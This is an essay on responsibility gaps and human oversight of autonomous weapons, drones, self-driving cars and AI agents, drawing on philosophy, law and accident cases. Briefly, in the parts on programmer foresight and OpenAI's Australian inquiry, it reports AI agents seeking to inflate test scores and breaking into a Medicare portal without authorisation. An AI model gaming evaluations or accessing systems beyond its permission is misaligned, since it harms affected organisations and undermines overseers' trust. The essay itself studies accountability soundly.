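The argument covers fewer weapons than its title suggests. Sparrow grouped the autonomous weapons of his day, including a cruise missile that could choose a target once it reached its area of operations, with other long-range weapons that may go astray. The Harpy munition probably belongs in that group too. The bombing he imagines is so disturbing because the machine understands that the soldiers have surrendered and kills them anyway. A real weapon is more likely to misread a raised arm, which is closer to a shell going astray. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* similarly notes that the gap is only as credible as the claim that the robots are autonomous.

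The comparison with child soldiers can also be used against Sparrow. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* describes an officer who arms a child, who then kills civilians, and suggests that most readers would hold the officer responsible. Sparrow could reply that the officer's real offence is arming a child, which is wrong even if nobody dies. But if sending out an armed agent that nobody controls is a serious wrong, then a commander who sends out an uncontrollable weapon has also done wrong, and somebody is to blame after all.

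### Whether the commander controls enough

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that commanders have more control than Sparrow allows. On his definition, which Amoroso and Tamburrini quote, a commander controls whether an outcome occurs if three conditions hold:

1. There is an order that she can give.
2. If she gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations.
3. If she did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

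If a commander orders a reliable weapon to bomb a certain building at noon and it does, she controls the bombing, because the weapon would have bombed the building on any similar day and would have left it alone without her order. If she instead orders the weapon to patrol a large region and attack any legitimate targets it finds, she does not control whether it bombs one particular truck, because on a similar day it might have found another truck or none. But she does control whether a weapon that might bomb something is over the region at all. Himmelreich concludes that this is enough control to make her responsible for the risk, even when the weapon attacks something it should not have.

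If each patrol has a 1% chance of ending in a wrongful attack, and the patrols are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful attack in 300 patrols is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. A general who orders all 300 can't predict when or where a wrongful attack will happen, but she can be nearly sure that one will happen if she gives the order and that none will if she doesn't. It would be strange to excuse her on the grounds that the statistics guaranteed nothing about a particular machine, as Matthias said of the lifts.

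Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that a commander has this kind of control only if the battlefield matches her expectations in every way that matters. In a crowded town where soldiers, civilians and several kinds of machine react to one another, she cannot be confident that it does. If the weapon then does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it, she can plead that unexpected events broke the connection between her order and the result. The people who built, programmed, approved and operated the weapon can plead something similar, since none of them could test it against every possible battlefield. International criminal law requires intent or knowledge, so a court might be unable to convict anyone.

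This defence works better against a criminal charge than against moral blame. A commander who cannot tell how a weapon will behave in a crowded town usually knows that she cannot tell. Susanne Burri, whose view Amoroso and Tamburrini also discuss, holds that a conscientious commander uses autonomous weapons only where the weapons can identify permissible targets. If she uses them anywhere else, she is responsible for the damage. She therefore has a reason not to launch the weapon on a confused battlefield, and can hardly use the confusion as an excuse afterwards. A gap in responsibility remains only if she had good grounds for thinking the weapon suitable but was wrong.

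*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* goes further and denies that responsibility requires control at the time of the harm. A driver who knows he has epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. He could not control the car during the seizure, but he knew about the risk, considered it and drove anyway. The chapter infers that people who take a risk are responsible for it and may deserve punishment if it leads to harm. This principle is too broad. Every driver knows that she might hit a cyclist, but few people would want to punish a careful driver who hit one because her well-maintained brakes suddenly failed. The driver with epilepsy deserves blame because the risk he took was unreasonable, and a commander's risk should be judged by the same standard. The chapter also allows for a possible gap in responsibility when nobody could have foreseen the harm.

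Another proposal, from Champagne and Tonkens in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, is that a person of sufficiently high standing could volunteer to accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever the machines do. Dismissing a general who had agreed to this would be fairer than dismissing one who had not, and the victims' families would have someone to confront. But agreeing to take the blame for an act does not make someone guilty of it.

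### Whether the programmer knows enough

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2017), Torben Swoboda argues that programmers have enough control and foresight to be responsible. In his view, they still control when and how a weapon learns from experience, and they can predict its "non-local" behaviour, which roughly means its overall tendencies as opposed to its individual choices. For example, the people who write a chess program cannot predict each of its moves, or they would be as good at chess as the program, but they can predict that it will try to win.

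His point about learning exposes a weakness in Sparrow's comparison with parents. Parents cannot stop their grown children from learning, but a programmer can end a weapon's training before delivery, so that every copy stays as the engineers tested it. Anyone who lets a weapon keep learning in the field has made a choice and can be asked to defend that choice. They may have no good defence if the army could have done the job just as well with a weapon that had stopped learning.

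The point about prediction is weaker. The knowledge condition concerns the kind of harm that occurred, and a programmer who knows that a weapon usually attacks tanks has not foreseen that it will attack a school bus. OpenAI's engineers could have predicted in July 2026 that their agents would look for ways to raise their test scores, but they could have inferred little from this about which company the agents would break into. General knowledge of a system's tendencies is enough for blame if the programmer learns of a serious danger from it and ignores that danger. If she learns only that something may go wrong somewhere, she should take precautions, but Swoboda's argument does not show that she is to blame if she takes them and harm still occurs.

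### Too many responsible people

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that many people are usually responsible for a harm caused by AI, and that the difficulty is how to deal with so many. Looking for a single culprit may therefore be a mistake. When a driverless vehicle kills someone, many people have contributed to the accident. Engineers wrote its steering software, a testing team looked for situations it could not handle, and other staff checked that it met the safety standards. Designers decided how it would alert its user, who then relied on it to some degree. Their work gave these people a duty to guard against such accidents. For Kiener, contributing to the accident and having this duty are enough to make a person responsible, whether or not they were at fault.

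Kiener uses "responsible" to mean answerable, not blameworthy. The people he calls responsible owe the victim's family an explanation if asked. In some cases, a person can meet that duty by explaining honestly that she did her best and that the failure was beyond her control. Matthias and Sparrow ask whom it would be fair to blame or punish, so Kiener could be right about who owes an explanation without having found anyone who deserves punishment. In *Responsibility gaps and technology*, Oimann and Tollon (2025) trace the whole problem to how people think about responsibility, not to advanced technology. This dispute supports them, since the same accident can have a dozen responsible people or none, depending on what "responsible" means.

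Sometimes, though, responsibility only seems to be missing because many people are each partly at fault. In March 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge, and nearly 200 people died. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep, nobody checked them, and the designers had not fitted a warning light. Some of these people were clearly to blame, although it was hard to work out how much blame each deserved.

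*Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that gaps in individual responsibility either reduce to this "problem of many hands" or force people to accept that groups can be responsible. If a company itself can be to blame, it might be at fault for a drone accident even though no employee was. That would close the gap, but Sparrow could not easily accept this solution, because a company can't suffer any more than a weapon can.

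### What would be bad about a gap

In 2022 the philosopher Peter Königs asked what would be wrong with a responsibility gap if there were one. The usual answers are that blame deters carelessness, victims need redress, somebody has to learn from the failure, and society should condemn serious wrongs in public.

Deterrence gives only limited support to the case for human control. Fear of blame can make people prevent only the harms they could foresee, and a true responsibility gap contains only harms that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* adds that a programmer may be able to stop a machine from repeating a mistake even if there is nobody to punish. Fines or insurance premiums can give somebody a reason to pay for that work. The greater danger is that companies will claim a gap where none exists. If they can escape blame by showing that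 they did not foresee a harm, they have a reason not to look for it, so only companies that looked hard should be able to use that excuse.

Redress for an accident, and learning from it, do not always require a culprit. Matthias notes that taxes and insurance already spread the cost of accidents for which nobody is to blame. If a drone injures a child, her parents may also want to know what happened and what the company will change. An engineer who joined the company a week later could tell them if she had access to the records and the authority to change the software. Blame may make learning harder, because people who fear it have a reason to hide evidence. The parents would still lack an apology from a wrongdoer, but nobody could give one if nobody had done wrong.

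Public condemnation is harder to replace. Amoroso and Tamburrini quote the Nuremberg tribunal's statement that international crimes "are committed by men, not by abstract entities" and that punishing those men is the only way to enforce the law. The handbook chapter answers that punishment is not the only way to recognise a victim's worth, because a funeral does so too. But people also hold funerals for those who die of heart attacks, so holding one does not declare that anyone did wrong. A court has nothing to condemn if nobody did wrong, but the families of Sparrow's surrendering soldiers would still see an army kill prisoners with impunity, and other armies might learn that they could avoid guilt by leaving such decisions to machines.

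In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher warned of a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish somebody for harm done by a robot but can find nobody who deserves it. They may then turn on a scapegoat. He later argued that some responsibility gaps are welcome because some decisions are tragic. A doctor with two dying patients and one ventilator will leave someone to die whatever she does, and she may feel guilty for years. Letting a machine choose might spare her that guilt.

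One reply is that bearing the burden is part of taking the patients seriously. Another is that somebody still has to decide how the machine will choose, so the hospital's ethics committee may end up with the responsibility the doctor has lost, though it could at least deliberate calmly and in advance. Danaher's argument, however, applies only where every option is bad. The commander of Sparrow's aircraft could have taken the soldiers prisoner, so the machine would not have spared her a tragic choice.

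### Drone accidents with and without negligence

Somebody would still be responsible for most accidents with delivery drones. If the company never tests its drones in gusty wind and one of them swings a parcel into a child's face, somebody has been careless, however autonomously the drone was flying. The same is true if engineers notice that the drones in one district are landing closer and closer to people and do nothing.

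Suppose instead that the company has tested its drones thoroughly. It knows that about one delivery in a million will injure somebody despite every reasonable precaution, a lower rate than for its vans. A gust stronger than any on record throws a drone against a boy and breaks his arm. The managers knowingly imposed this risk, so they should have to justify it. If they can, blaming them for the boy's injury seems no fairer than blaming a careful van driver for a collision she could not have avoided. Nobody is then to blame, but this is bad luck rather than a responsibility gap, because a human pilot caught in the same gust would not have been to blame either.

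A responsibility gap can arise only when the people involved have been careful but the machine does something a careful person would not do. Suppose each delivery drone learns from its own flights. Over several weeks, one learns to save battery power by releasing parcels from slightly higher up wherever the ground looks soft. The engineers have limited what the drones can learn and watched for strange behaviour, but have seen none. One afternoon, the drone drops a two-kilogram parcel onto a girl asleep on a blanket. A courier who dropped it on her from a balcony without checking who was below would be to blame, but there may be nobody to blame for what the drone did.

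Even here, a critic could ask why the company let its drones learn in people's gardens. It could have collected data from every flight, trained new software in the office and tested each version before release. If that would have cost little and made the accident much less likely, the company was negligent. The responsibility gap remains only if the benefits of learning in use justified the risk, or if the same accident could have happened with the tested software.

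Adding a supervisor would provide someone to blame fairly only if she had enough information and enough time to intervene. If her screen showed the girl clearly and she had time to stop the drone, she would be to blame for not stopping it. If the screen showed only a crumpled blanket, she would have approved the drop in good faith and be as blameless as the engineers. If she had only half a second to react, it would be unfair to blame her whatever she saw.

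### How much of the argument survives

The disputed premise is only that, for *some* harms, nobody behind them will meet both conditions, and the case of the sleeping girl is enough to make that true. But careful human drivers also cause deaths for which nobody is to blame, and hardly anyone concludes that people should stop driving. Anyone who uses the accountability argument to justify restricting autonomous machines has to show that the machines will cause such harms often, or that the harms will be of a kind that should not go unanswered.

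Neither seems likely for the parcel drone. Its victims can receive compensation and an explanation without anyone being blamed, and most of its accidents will be somebody's fault or bad luck. The argument gives the company a good reason to limit what its drones can learn and where they can fly, and to name the people who set those limits. Those people can then foresee the kinds of harm that remain. The argument gives the company little reason to have someone watch every landing.

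The case is stronger for weapons because the harm may be the killing of prisoners or civilians, criminal courts need a defendant who acted with intent or knowledge, and an army may welcome an excuse to avoid blame. Sparrow's standard, that it should not be typically impossible to hold anyone responsible, could rule out a weapon that learns in the field and searches a crowded city for targets for days. It would probably permit a system that shoots down missiles approaching a ship, because the captain who switches it on knows roughly what it will fire at.

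Filler (2026) argues in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* that the moral burden of killing should stay with the people who decide when and how to use force. He adds that a commander may also have dirty hands if she rejects AI that could reasonably have reduced harm to civilians. Sparrow's case against deployment is therefore most convincing for weapons whose commanders cannot say, before launch, what kinds of target the weapons might wrongly attack and why that risk is worth taking.

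## Accountability without control, and blame without control

The accountability argument assumes that nobody can fairly answer for a machine's actions unless somebody controls it. But accountability may not require control, since the law can make people answer for a machine that has no operator. That would make a supervisor less necessary. Adding a supervisor can also create an injustice if the public or a court blames her for harm she could hardly have prevented.

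### Paying without being at fault

Strict liability is the simplest way to make somebody answer for a machine that has no operator. The victim of a drone accident has to show only that the drone caused her injury, whereas under an ordinary negligence rule she must also show that the company was careless. If, as before, the company's drones injure one person per million deliveries despite every reasonable precaution, and the average injury costs £200,000, strict liability adds 20p to the cost of each delivery. Under a negligence rule the company would pay nothing, because it was careful, and the victims would bear the loss. The extra 20p gives the company a reason to look for new precautions and to give up deliveries that are not worth the injuries they cause.

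Whoever pays for an accident may have had no control over the system that caused it. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim directly, although it neither built nor drove the car. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to find out which part of the software failed, but she may be compensated without learning what happened and without anyone having to justify what they did.

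### Answering without being at fault

Kiener holds that even blameless people may owe a victim an explanation, a duty he calls *strict moral answerability*. His main example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The driver caused the death and, like every driver, had an obligation to guard against collisions. If the child's parents ask, he must tell them what happened, assure them that he took care, and acknowledge his part in the death.

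Proving that he was careful does not free a defendant from strict liability. Similarly, a lorry driver who has harmed a child can avoid blame by showing that he was careful, but he still has to answer the parents.

Kiener builds on the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason to do something remains even after a person fails to do it. Someone who promised to visit a sick friend and missed the last train still has a reason to telephone, or to go the next day. Similarly, Kiener argues, the driver's reasons for avoiding the child still apply to him after the accident. If he called the death bad luck and said it had nothing to do with him, he would disrespect the parents. Kiener argues that strict answerability best explains why that would be wrong, but admits that this argument is not conclusive.

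A critic could agree that the driver should talk to the parents but call this decency rather than responsibility. The philosopher David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and a blameless driver has no decision to reconsider. Baum, Kiener and colleagues defend Kiener's reply in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026). They argue that although the driver had no chance to respond to the danger at the moment of the collision, he could respond beforehand to the reasons against hitting anyone, by taking precautions such as checking his brakes.

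This reply shows that strict answerability still depends on a kind of control. Somebody must have had an earlier chance to make the harm less likely, even if nobody controlled the machine when it did the harm. An engineer who tested the drone's software had that chance, but the insurer who pays for the accident may not have.

Baum and colleagues apply the idea to AI agents, using the example of a research group head whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. She can't check each one without losing the benefit of the agent, so she gives it rules and priorities in advance and reviews what it has done. Suppose the agent declines a student's requests for supervision week after week. The student may ask her for an explanation even though she never saw the requests. She might justify the refusals by pointing to urgent deadlines, or concede that her rules were inadequate but explain why she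 could not reasonably have noticed. She is open to blame only if she can do neither. If her rules were sound and the agent did not follow them, the company that supplied it must answer for the refusals.

In one of Kiener's examples, a car has software that speeds it up when the road looks clear but sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Its owner has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Kiener holds that the software designer and the owner must both answer to the victims, and that neither can refuse on the grounds that the other already has.

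Requiring that a person *caused* the harm leads to an odder result. In another of Kiener's examples, the owner's settings make a car accelerate and crash. Without those settings, a fault in a backup system would have caused the same crash. Kiener says that only the owner is answerable, because the designer of the backup did not cause anything. A safety regulator would want to question the designer at least as urgently, since other cars may have the same fault. So accountability in the ordinary sense, where investigators can demand an explanation, has to cover more people than strict moral answerability does.

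### The British law on self-driving cars

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 attempts to settle in advance who is responsible for a self-driving car. Before anyone may legally use such a car, a company must obtain authorisation for it and become its *authorised self-driving entity*. That company, which might be the manufacturer or the software developer, is responsible for the way the car drives. The Act requires the government to set safety principles that aim to make these cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. If a car runs a red light, the regulator can fine the company, order it to fix the problem, or withdraw the authorisation. A company that conceals or falsifies safety information commits a crime, and the penalty is heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured.

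The person in the driving seat is a *user-in-charge* while the car drives itself. Prosecutors cannot charge her for the way it drives, for example with dangerous driving if it hits a cyclist. She must still be fit to drive, and she keeps duties unconnected with driving, such as making sure the car is insured and children wear seat belts. The car may issue a *transition demand*, a signal to take over within a set time. Her immunity ends when that time runs out, even if she has not taken the wheel.

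Under this scheme, a person's criminal liability for driving follows her practical control over it quite closely. She doesn't have to watch the road for mistakes the car has failed to notice, and she becomes liable only after she has had a warning and enough time to act on it. Whether the time is enough in practice will depend on the limits the regulator approves.

The Act also leaves some harm for which nobody is criminally liable. A person who kills a pedestrian by carelessly running a red light may go to prison. If an authorised car makes the same mistake, its company may pay a penalty and lose its authorisation, but there may be nobody to convict unless somebody hid safety information or the company's management was grossly negligent. Parliament in effect accepted a responsibility gap in the criminal law and instead provided compensation for victims and a regulator. The Act also provides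 for inspectors who investigate accidents to prevent similar ones, not to assign blame.

In June 2025 the government said it would implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027, but would start one part early so that companies could run small taxi and bus services without safety drivers from spring 2026. On that timetable, the immunity does not yet protect anyone, and no court has had to decide whether a car gave its user a fair chance to take over.

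### How OpenAI answered to the Australian parliament

A recent Australian case had no equivalent of the British scheme. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got into a private statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI said that nobody had intended this and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised before a parliamentary committee in Sydney. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), Kwon appeared because the company's head, Sam Altman, had declined to.

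The committee asked mainly about the delay. OpenAI had learned of the breach in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it wrote to a publicly listed email address. Kwon said the company had wanted to establish more of the facts first. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he also said staff had treated the matter as a "technical situation" and looked for technical contacts. He did not defend either decision, and called the company's response "not good enough".

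This was a real answer in Kiener's terms, because Kwon explained why the company had acted as it did, acknowledged its fault and said what would change. OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training and notifies affected organisations even when it has only partial information. Kwon said it had told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. None of this required an operator to have controlled the agent. The committee could question OpenAI because the company had built the agent, tested it and decided whom to tell.

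However, the committee could ask its questions only because OpenAI had reported itself. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might otherwise have gone undiscovered, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Baum and colleagues describe answerability as a power that the injured party holds over whoever must answer. The Australian government had that power from June but could not use it until September, because it did not know about the breach. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic both told the committee that they would welcome a duty to report such incidents. Disclosure had until then been voluntary.

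The hearing did not settle whether anyone had broken the law. Associated Press' *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said in September that an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. In November, Albanese did not directly answer a reporter who asked whether the company had escaped charges because it had technically broken no law. HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* reported that OpenAI was not expected to face consequences. An apology on the company's behalf also does not establish which of its employees, if any, should have prevented the breach.

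The government then accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the case. According to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, these include mandatory reporting, and the government would also set up a regulator able to impose significant penalties. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes another proposal, a new crime of "failure to prevent". A company would commit it if a model it developed caused harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent that harm. A careful company would have a defence, so this would not be strict liability. But prosecutors would not need to find an operator who intended the harm or could have stopped it, which would remove much of the difficulty that autonomous agents create for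 criminal law.

### Why compensation cannot replace punishment

Amoroso and Tamburrini would not accept any of these arrangements as a substitute for individual criminal guilt in war. They argue that the different kinds of responsibility complement one another and are not interchangeable. For example, a state can owe compensation for a massacre while the officer who ordered it goes to prison. If machines take over the decisions that would have made an officer guilty, the state may go on paying compensation while courts can convict fewer people.

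This is a strong objection to letting armies pay compensation instead of being punished for war crimes. A rich state could treat compensation as another cost of fighting, like fuel. The objection has less force for the Medicare breach, whose direct effects Albanese called minor, or for most road accidents, which are not crimes even when a person is driving.

The reply also does not show that adding an operator would solve the problem, because she too might lack the required intent or knowledge. Amoroso and Tamburrini recognise this and warn that a person who supervises decisions made at superhuman speed has only the illusion of control. Unless she has real control, the person they call an accountability attractor will be blamed unfairly.

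### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this danger the *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a 2019 article, Elish argued that the human in an automated system can similarly absorb the moral and legal blame when the whole system fails. Unlike a car's crumple zone, a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the organisation behind it at the expense of the nearest person.

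Elish's cases include the Three Mile Island accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. Public accounts of both tended to emphasize human error, although faulty instruments and automation had contributed to the operators' mistakes. Elish thinks this happens because designers, managers and machines now share control over such systems, while people still think of responsibility as belonging to one person at the controls.

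David Abbink, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, applies the idea to partly automated cars, where manufacturers automate what they can and leave the rest to the driver. In an interview published by the university, *Ensuring that humans don’t become a machine's moral crumple zone* (2023), he proposes that a person's responsibility should be proportional to their ability and authority to control the system. A driver who had too little time to take over from the autopilot would then not be responsible for the crash. The standard also implies that a driver who had enough time but did not take over bears some of the responsibility, so not every blamed operator is a crumple zone.

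### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was at the wheel.

The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not prosecute, found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 metres away. The software repeatedly reclassified her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle. Each change erased the record of her earlier movements, so the software could not work out that she was crossing the car's path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road anywhere other than at a pedestrian crossing.

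The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait another second before reacting, to prevent the car from braking hard at false alarms. The warning to Vasquez therefore sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was about four metres from Herzberg. The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking, but Uber disabled this while Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the accident with that braking switched on, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them.

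Vasquez's job was to watch the road. If it had been to respond to warnings, nobody could fairly have blamed her. Investigators found that she had looked away from the road for about a third of the trip, and that a television programme was streaming on her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact. Her lawyers later said she had only been listening to the programme and had been reading work messages. The Tempe police concluded that an attentive driver could have stopped the car more than 12 metres short of Herzberg.

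The safety board gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because of her phone. But it also found that Uber had assessed the risks inadequately, supervised its drivers poorly and done too little about the well-known tendency of people to stop paying attention when they monitor automation. It traced all three failures to a poor safety culture. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the staff in each test car from two to one. Cameras recorded the drivers, but managers rarely checked the recordings. The board also pointed to Arizona's weak oversight of testing and to Herzberg's decision to cross where she did.

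Prosecutors distributed the consequences differently. In 2019 a county attorney found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The following year, a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the death.

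Elish's term fits the distribution of blame in this case better than it fits Vasquez's conduct. Vasquez had working brakes, a clear duty and several seconds in which to act, so by Abbink's standard she bears real responsibility. But managers at Uber had months to act, and they controlled the staffing, the software delay and the emergency braking. Several people could have prevented the death, but prosecutors charged only Vasquez. She had enough control to be guilty, which made it easier to overlook the managers' guilt.

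### The Benavides verdict

A civil jury can divide blame in a way a criminal court cannot. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a junction at the end of the road at about 60 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

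Tesla blamed McGee alone. He had kept his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed. He admitted fault but testified that he had trusted the technology too much and had expected it to brake for an obstacle. Lawyers for the victims argued that Tesla had encouraged that trust and had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, for a total of about $243 million. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to set the verdict aside, leaving Tesla to seek a reversal on appeal.

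The verdict divides responsibility into shares, which Kiener says one should not do, but the two can be reconciled. A jury has to divide the compensation because the victims should not recover the same loss twice. Explanations do not have to be divided, so Tesla can owe the families a full account of its design decisions, and McGee can owe them a full account of his driving.

In both Tempe and Key Largo, the person at the wheel could have prevented a death but looked away, and a company had designed the system that person was using. The Florida jury could hold the company responsible without excusing the driver. But a single verdict is weak evidence of how other juries will treat such cases, especially as juries in two Californian trials in 2023 found for Tesla. The verdict also depended on the victims being willing to go to trial. An early settlement, as in Tempe, spares a company from defending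 its decisions in public.

### How people divide blame in experiments

Experiments suggest that Tesla's defence appeals to a common intuition. In 2020 Edmond Awad and colleagues published studies in which people read about a car that had killed a pedestrian while two drivers shared control of it. The primary driver steered, while the secondary driver watched and could step in. In the most relevant versions, one driver was a human and the other a machine. In some versions only one driver made a mistake. For example, the primary driver was steering safely when the secondary driver took over and hit the pedestrian. In others, both drivers made mistakes. The primary driver headed for the pedestrian, and the secondary driver failed to step in.

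When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, as in the Tempe crash, participants blamed the machine less than the human. Awad and colleagues concluded that the public may react too weakly to faults in automated cars as long as people share control of them, and that juries may therefore be a poor way to set safety standards.

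In a 2022 study by Niek Beckers, Abbink and colleagues, participants judged crashes of partly automated cars and assigned responsibility to the driver, the car and its manufacturer. They recognised that the automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash, but still held the driver primarily responsible. Abbink attributes this to most people not realising how badly automation affects a driver's ability to intervene. Participants may instead have been judging the driver's earlier choice to rely on the system. That would be less unreasonable, since a driver who starts using a system she knows she cannot supervise has had a chance to take precautions, much like Kiener's lorry driver.

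The pattern changes when there is no driver to blame. In later experiments by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, participants judged a collision that was another road user's fault. They still held the maker of a driverless car more liable than a human driver in the same position, because they easily imagined how the car might have avoided the crash.

The Benavides verdict suggests that jurors who hear weeks of evidence about software and design may judge differently from people who read a short description. Even so, the pattern of blame in these findings gives companies a bad incentive. If the public blames the human whenever the human and the machine both fail, a company can protect its reputation by keeping a person at the controls, even one who rarely catches an error. A company that removes that person may attract more blame even if its machine is no more dangerous.

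### When an operator can fairly answer

Whether an operator adds accountability depends largely on how her employer has set up her job. Suppose the delivery company tells its supervisor to approve 300 landings an hour. She has 12 seconds for each, including the time to find the drone on the map, and her manager complains when she falls behind. If she approves a landing on a sleeping cat, the company can produce a record with her name on it, but the record shows only that somebody pressed a button. The person who set the quota had more influence over the accident than she did, and could have foreseen it more easily.

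Suppose instead that she handles 20 landings an hour and sees each garden from two angles. She can refuse a landing without losing pay, and the company regularly checks how well she does. If she then approves the landing on the cat because she was reading her messages, it is fair to blame her. The company also has a person who decided that this landing should go ahead and can say why, which no insurer could provide.

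Either way, Uber should have to answer for its own choices. It had given Vasquez enough control to make her partly to blame, but she could not have told a court why the software waited a second before reacting, or why the company no longer had a colleague ride with her. When the operator takes all the responsibility for an accident, investigators lose the explanations that only the designers and managers can give.

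One way to protect operators is to put the burden of proof on the organisation. The British immunity works roughly like this, because the user-in-charge is not responsible for the driving until the car has warned her and given her time to respond. A weapons programme or a delivery company could adopt the same rule by treating its operators as blameless unless its records show that they had the relevant information, enough time to use it, and the authority to refuse. The organisation would then have to keep good records and design a job that a person can do, or accept the blame.

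Kiener's idea of answerability also suggests a way to recognise an operator whose oversight is only nominal. On an ordinary day, her supervisors can ask her why she approved the machine's last ten actions. If she can give her own reasons, she is in a position to answer for an accident. If she can say only that the system recommended them, she will be there mainly to take the blame for actions that only the system's designers can explain.

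## Where safety and accountability require different things

Some arrangements may provide both safety and accountability, but a person overseeing a machine can meet the standard for one and fail the standard for the other. A supervisor who can explain all her decisions may still make the machine less safe than it would be without her. Another may prevent most bad landings by acting on hunches she can't explain. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, looked for a kind of control that would avoid unreasonable risks and also preserve human responsibility.

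### The two arguments side by side

The table compares what each argument implies for a person such as the drone supervisor.

| Question | Safety argument | Accountability argument |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as success? | The machine does less harm with her than without her. | Somebody can fairly answer for the harm that the machine does. |
| What evidence could refute the argument? | A trial in which the machine does no more harm without her. | Proof that, even without her, somebody could have influenced and foreseen each serious harm. |
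| Where in the system's life should she sit? | Wherever she prevents the most harm, which may be the design office. | Wherever she can still affect the outcome and understand the risk. |
| What must she know? | Enough to tell bad actions from good ones. | Enough to foresee the kind of harm and give reasons for her decision. |
| Does the reason lapse once machines outperform people? | Yes, if her interventions then do more harm than good. | No, but someone other than a supervisor may be the right person to answer. |
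| Is she any use if she cannot change the outcome? | Only if her reports help to prevent later accidents. | She can explain what happened, but nobody can fairly blame her for it. |

If the company had a person supervise half of its flights and those flights did more harm than the rest, it would have no safety reason to keep the supervisor. That result would not weaken the accountability argument, because it doesn't show who could have foreseen each accident. A critic of that argument would have to either find a person behind each accident who met both conditions for blame or deny that anyone needs to answer for such harm, a claim no experiment can settle.

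The arguments also differ over who needs to know what. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) holds that operators under meaningful human control must know that a system is reliable and suited to its context. For safety, it may be enough that the engineers know this. They can tell the supervisor to ground the fleet above a certain wind speed, and the rule will work even if she doesn't know why they chose that speed. But blaming her for a crash in a lighter wind would be fair only if she knew of the danger or should have known.

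The opening section suggested that the purpose of control decides where to place the human. Accountability might seem to leave a company more freedom in that choice than safety does, but it requires more than a clear assignment of the role. A clear assignment can secure an explanation after an accident, while fair blame also depends on what the person could know and do. Suppose the company draws lots each month to decide which employee will answer for drone accidents. Investigators would know whom to call, and she could read the records and report what happened. But if she worked in the payroll office, nobody could fairly blame her for a crash.

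### What the drone experiment found

Most experiments on supervision measure how well people decide. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) also measured whether people felt responsible for the result. Its 274 participants each watched ten videos of a delivery drone flying by itself. After 30 seconds, a sound signalled a critical situation, such as strong wind, a broken propeller or a nearby obstacle, and the display highlighted the relevant readings. The video stopped ten seconds later, and participants had seven seconds to pick one of six actions or refuse them all. They could make the drone fly higher, lower, left or right, land it at once, or land it at a particular place.

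A simulated AI system greyed out some of the six actions as unsafe. Depending on their group, participants could select one, two, four or all six. In each of the first nine situations, only one action would save the drone, and participants could always select it. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone would experience at least one. Participants then rated their agreement with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale.

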